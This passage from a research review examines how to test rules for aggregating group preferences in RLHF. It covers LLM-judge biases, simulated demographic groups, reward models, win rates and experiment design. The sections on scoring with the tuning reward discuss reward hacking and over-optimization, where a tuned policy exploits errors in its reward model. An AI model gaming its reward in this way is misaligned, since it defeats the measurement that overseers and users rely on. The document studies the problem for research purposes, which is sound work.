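Even a very large prompt set would not remove a judge's systematic errors. The studies collected in *Play Favorites* (2025) found that language-model judges can favor an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that the preference for writing like their own extends to any text that is predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it.

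Position bias is the easiest to correct. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 10% of comparisons, and the tuned model should win 60%. Its measured win rate is 64% if its answer always comes first and 54% if it always comes second. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and declaring a tie, or asking a person, when the verdict flips. Only averaging the two orders would give 59%, which is slightly too close to 50%, but the order of the answers would no longer favor either model.

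Length bias is harder to correct because some groups care about length. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people. The human figure may reflect a real preference for fuller answers. If one group in a test wants concise answers and another wants informative ones, correcting for length, for example by cutting the longer answer to near the length of the shorter one, would remove the difference under study. The correction would make sense if all users had the same tastes.

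If the judge's bias toward longer answers isn't corrected, it also distorts the comparison between groups. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons the judge picks the longer answer regardless of the group's instruction, and that the tuned model writes shorter answers than its opponent for the concise group and longer ones for the informative group. If both groups' true win rates are 50%, the measured rates will be 45% for the concise group and 55% for the informative group, a ten-point gap that the aggregation rule did not cause.

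*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that fitting a statistical model to more verdicts from the same judge can't separate the judge's bias from quality, because the two are perfectly confounded in comparisons alone. It proposes checking the judge against a few trusted labels or using paired renderings of the items. In its tests of 15 judges, length bias was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so the size of the bias in an older experiment has to be measured on the judge used there.

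### Whose preferences a simulated group has

In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment, GPT-4 supplied the groups' preferences and later judged the tuned models. Using GPT-4 for both is consistent if the "expert" group means GPT-4 instructed to prefer expert answers. The win rate then measures how well tuning recovered GPT-4's interpretation of that instruction. Any conclusion about people with doctorates would also require evidence that they choose as GPT-4 does.

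Several studies have tested the equivalent assumption for demographic groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters with 971 human annotators, who had rated posts, comments and emails for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. It scored how closely each model's distribution over a five-point scale matched each group's, from 0 (the greatest possible distance) to 1 (a perfect match).

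Without any demographic instruction, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Scores for White and Black annotators differed by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. A difference of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the scale.

Telling an instruction-tuned model whose perspective to take did not reliably help. It appeared to have little effect on average across groups, but it brought models closer to majority groups and farther from minority groups. This pattern was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes in one profile made the harm worse. Larger models were also affected.

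Simulating a group with a language model can replace disagreement within the group with a single opinion. In one example, four men and four women rated the same Reddit comment, and both groups had the same average. The men's ratings clustered in and just below the middle of the scale, while two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, instructed to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four people are far too few to represent women, but a reward model fitted to those simulated choices would make the group look more united than it is.

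*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models that answered survey questions in the role of demographic groups. Two models' answers were farther from the groups' real opinions than a random baseline. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared model and human labels for content moderation. On three datasets, models aligned least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth, the pattern varied by model.

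*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Using three models and four datasets, it found that demographic differences were not the main influence on a model's agreement with annotators. The best predictor was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves, and the researchers concluded that models can label social science data without substantial harm to representation. Even if this holds for agreement overall, a model can still simulate a particular minority badly, which is a serious error in a maximin experiment if that group determines the objective.

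Checking a judge against a mixed panel of people may not reveal such an error. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes simulations with ten annotators divided into two groups, with splits ranging from 9+1 to 5+5. A judge that followed only the larger group could pass validation because it agreed with most of the panel, even when it was somewhat noisier than the people. A judge that represented both groups equally passed less often when the groups were unequal in size. An experimenter who wants to weight the groups equally would therefore have to validate the judge on each group separately.

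### Groups that make compromise easy or hard

Defining groups by a style preference, such as brevity, avoids much of this problem because a formula can measure brevity and most language models can interpret a request for it. But the experimenter then decides how much the groups conflict.

Suppose the two groups' rewards for answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The groups then disagree on a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of random answer pairs. A model tuned equally for both gives each group a fraction $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ of the improvement it would get from a model tuned for it alone, at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The table applies these formulas to designs like those in the experiments, assuming the separate qualities have equal variance.

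| Group 1 and group 2 | Correlation | Pairs in dispute | Share of own best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity; 70% sentiment and 30% brevity | 0.39 | 37% | 83% |
| Sentiment; brevity | 0 | 50% | 71% |
| 20% correctness in both, with 80% brevity or 80% Socratic style | −0.41 | 64% | 54% |
| Exact opposites | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Sentiment and brevity are assumed to be unrelated in the first two rows, and brevity and Socratic style are assumed to have a correlation of −0.5 in the third. Real scores won't follow these assumptions exactly, but the pattern is general. No answer can please both groups if their preferences are opposite, but many can if the preferences are unrelated, even though the groups then disagree about half of all random pairs.

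The calculation also shows that conflict between groups is not enough to make the rules choose differently. If both groups start with the same value and have rewards on the same scale, the attainable pairs of values are symmetric, and the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules all choose the equal compromise whenever $\rho$ is above −1. The rules diverge when one group has more at stake, starts from a worse position or is harder to please. An experiment with two symmetric groups could therefore involve strong conflict and still find no difference between the rules.

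### Scoring with the reward used for tuning

When the reward model that guided tuning also scores the result, it overstates the improvement. Tuning favors answers with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high by mistake. Suppose a developer picks the best of 1,000 answers using a score whose variance is half true reward and half independent error. The winner's score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of the true reward above average, but its true reward will be only about 2.3 above average.

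The overstatement should be largest for the groups where the reward model is noisiest, which are likely to be those with few labels. A maximin result scored this way would therefore look too good for the group it is meant to protect.

With enough optimization, the true reward can fall while the estimated reward keeps rising, a problem called over-optimization. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimized against those. As the tuned policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined.

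The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization still occurs at various model sizes in RLHF, in direct methods such as DPO, and in systems that select among finished answers. It can appear before training has completed one pass through the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then selected or reweighted answers using the smaller models. The highest attainable gain in gold reward grew roughly as

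$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The pattern also held when they made the labels noisy enough to change 33.6% of them. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

If the same law applied to each group separately, it would create a problem for maximin. A group that supplies 1% of 300,000 comparisons has 3,000. Ignoring constants, its attainable gain would be about 80% of what the full dataset would allow, which is a small loss. But the suitable drift from the starting model also depends on $\log M$, which is 8.0 for the small group and 12.6 for the full dataset. A developer who sets one KL penalty to suit the full dataset may therefore let the policy drift too far for the minority's reward model to remain reliable. No experiment described here has tested this prediction.

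An independent gold reward reveals over-optimization because the tuned policy never trains on it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gold model is usually larger than the model trained to imitate it, much as a reward model is a simplified imitation of human judgment. In two of the three tasks studied by Mukherjee and colleagues, the two models were the same size. GPT-2 Large supplied the gold scores for Socratic style, helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was also the base of the reward models used in tuning. Models with the same architecture and similar pretraining may make the same mistakes, so the gold score could miss some of the errors that tuning exploited.

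A high gold reward also doesn't show that the reward measures the right thing. The simulated majority in the film-review task cared only about length, so a one-word review would score almost perfectly even if no person would want to read it.

The tuned policy also needs to be tested directly, even when the reward model is accurate on held-out comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) lists several studies that treat reward model accuracy and policy performance as separate measurements. Park and colleagues showed that personalized reward models predict real annotators' choices better than a pooled model does, but a policy tuned on the personalized models will produce answers unlike the ones the annotators compared.

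### Equal rewards and unequal win rates

Maximin tuning raises the lowest average reward across groups, but most evaluations report win rates, which depend on the opponent and count a narrow win as much as a large one. Suppose a tuned model gives two groups a reward of 0.5 on every prompt. Its opponent gives group 1 a reward of 0.45 on every prompt, and gives group 2 a reward of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The tuned model wins 100% of comparisons for group 1 and 50% for group 2, although both groups get the same reward from it.

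The worst-off group can even differ between the two measures. The table shows results from the arithmetic experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues under ordinary maximin tuning. The opponent was a policy tuned directly on the gold rewards.

| Minority share | Minority score | Majority score | Minority win rate | Majority win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.405 | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.687 | 4.9% | 30.4% |
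| 10% | 0.194 | 0.574 | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.538 | 30.5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.522 | 31.7% | 3.2% |

The minority has the lower score in all five runs but the higher win rate in four of them. Much of this is due to the opponent, which scored 0.784 for the majority and only 0.415 for the minority, so the majority's wins required much higher scores. The scores also show that maximin need not equalize rewards even with perfect information, because it stops raising the lowest reward when no available policy can raise it further.

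The two measures also conflicted on film reviews, where SharedRep raised the majority's average score but lowered its win rate at three of the four minority shares.

One could instead apply the three rules to the groups' win rates. These lie between 0 and 1, so they avoid the arbitrary zero points and scales of reward models. But changing the opponent could change which policy a rule selects, and a group with a lot at stake would have no more influence than one with little at stake.

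### Model size

Nearly all of the tuned models are small. Mukherjee and colleagues used models ranging from GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) to Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion). The models in the survey-based experiments had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and the largest models used by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Xiong and Singh had 7 billion. Bakker and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, but applied their welfare functions only to its finished drafts.

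None of these studies compares the same rules at several model sizes within one family. Srewa and colleagues' follow-up comes closest, with models of 0.6, 2 and 3 billion parameters, but each comes from a different family. It is therefore unclear whether the effect of an aggregation rule grows or shrinks with model size.

Related evidence is mixed. The strongest judges showed no length bias, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that even models with 70 billion parameters made errors when simulating minorities. The relation between data and attainable reward had the same form for reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

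Greater model capability could have an effect in either direction. A more capable model may find answers that satisfy both groups, such as an explanation that is short but complete, which would make the choice of rule matter less. But it may also be better at exploiting a minority's weak reward model. If the groups want exact opposites, extra capability can't create a compromise.

### What small synthetic tests do well

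In a synthetic test, the experimenter writes the groups' reward functions and can therefore calculate how much each group lost compared with the best available policy. With human annotators, researchers can't observe that loss directly, and a poor result might come from the aggregation rule, the reward model or careless labeling.

The experimenter can also change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues could reduce a minority's share from 20% to 1% without changing what the minority wanted. A survey that recruited fewer members of a real minority would probably also recruit different people. The simulations in *AltRA-Test* gave each group its own known label for every item, which made it possible to detect a judge that passed validation while ignoring the smaller group.

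Zhong and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times at each sample size. Experiments on small language models can also be repeated, since tuning a one-billion-parameter model dozens of times costs far less than one large run. However, the language-model experiments so far include few repeated runs.

If a rule fails with two clearly defined groups and clean labels, it is unlikely to do better with many overlapping groups and noisy labels. Success in the easy case is much weaker evidence that a rule will work in the hard one.

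### An adequate comparison

A convincing experiment would tune five models from the same starting point and the same comparisons: one on pooled data, one on pooled data with groups weighted equally, and one each under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. The last three would use identical group reward models, so that only the rule differs. The experimenter would fix the zero point and scale of the rewards in advance, repeat the analysis with a second normalization, and compare the models at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

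The synthetic part would use groups with conflicting preferences and unequal stakes, because the rules can give the same result when groups are symmetric. Five training runs per model at each minority share (50%, 20% and 5%) would total 75 runs, which is practical at one or two billion parameters. The gold reward should come from a larger model of a different family. Repeating the runs at one minority share with a much larger model from the same family as the tuned models would test the effect of scale.

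The human part would use comparisons that identify the annotator, with at least two from each person and many people judging the same answers. Different members of the same groups would then evaluate the tuned models. They should directly compare answers from models tuned under different rules, because comparing each model with a common opponent adds noise, and they should not know which model wrote which answer. With about 1,100 prompts, a true win rate of 53% would be two standard errors above an even split. Comparing three pairs of rules in two groups would therefore take about 6,600 judgments, spread over enough people that a few raters could not decide the result.

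For each group, the report would give the average reward, win rate and answer length, along with their variation between training runs. It would also give the results under leximin, which needs no extra training if the experimenter applies it to the finished models.
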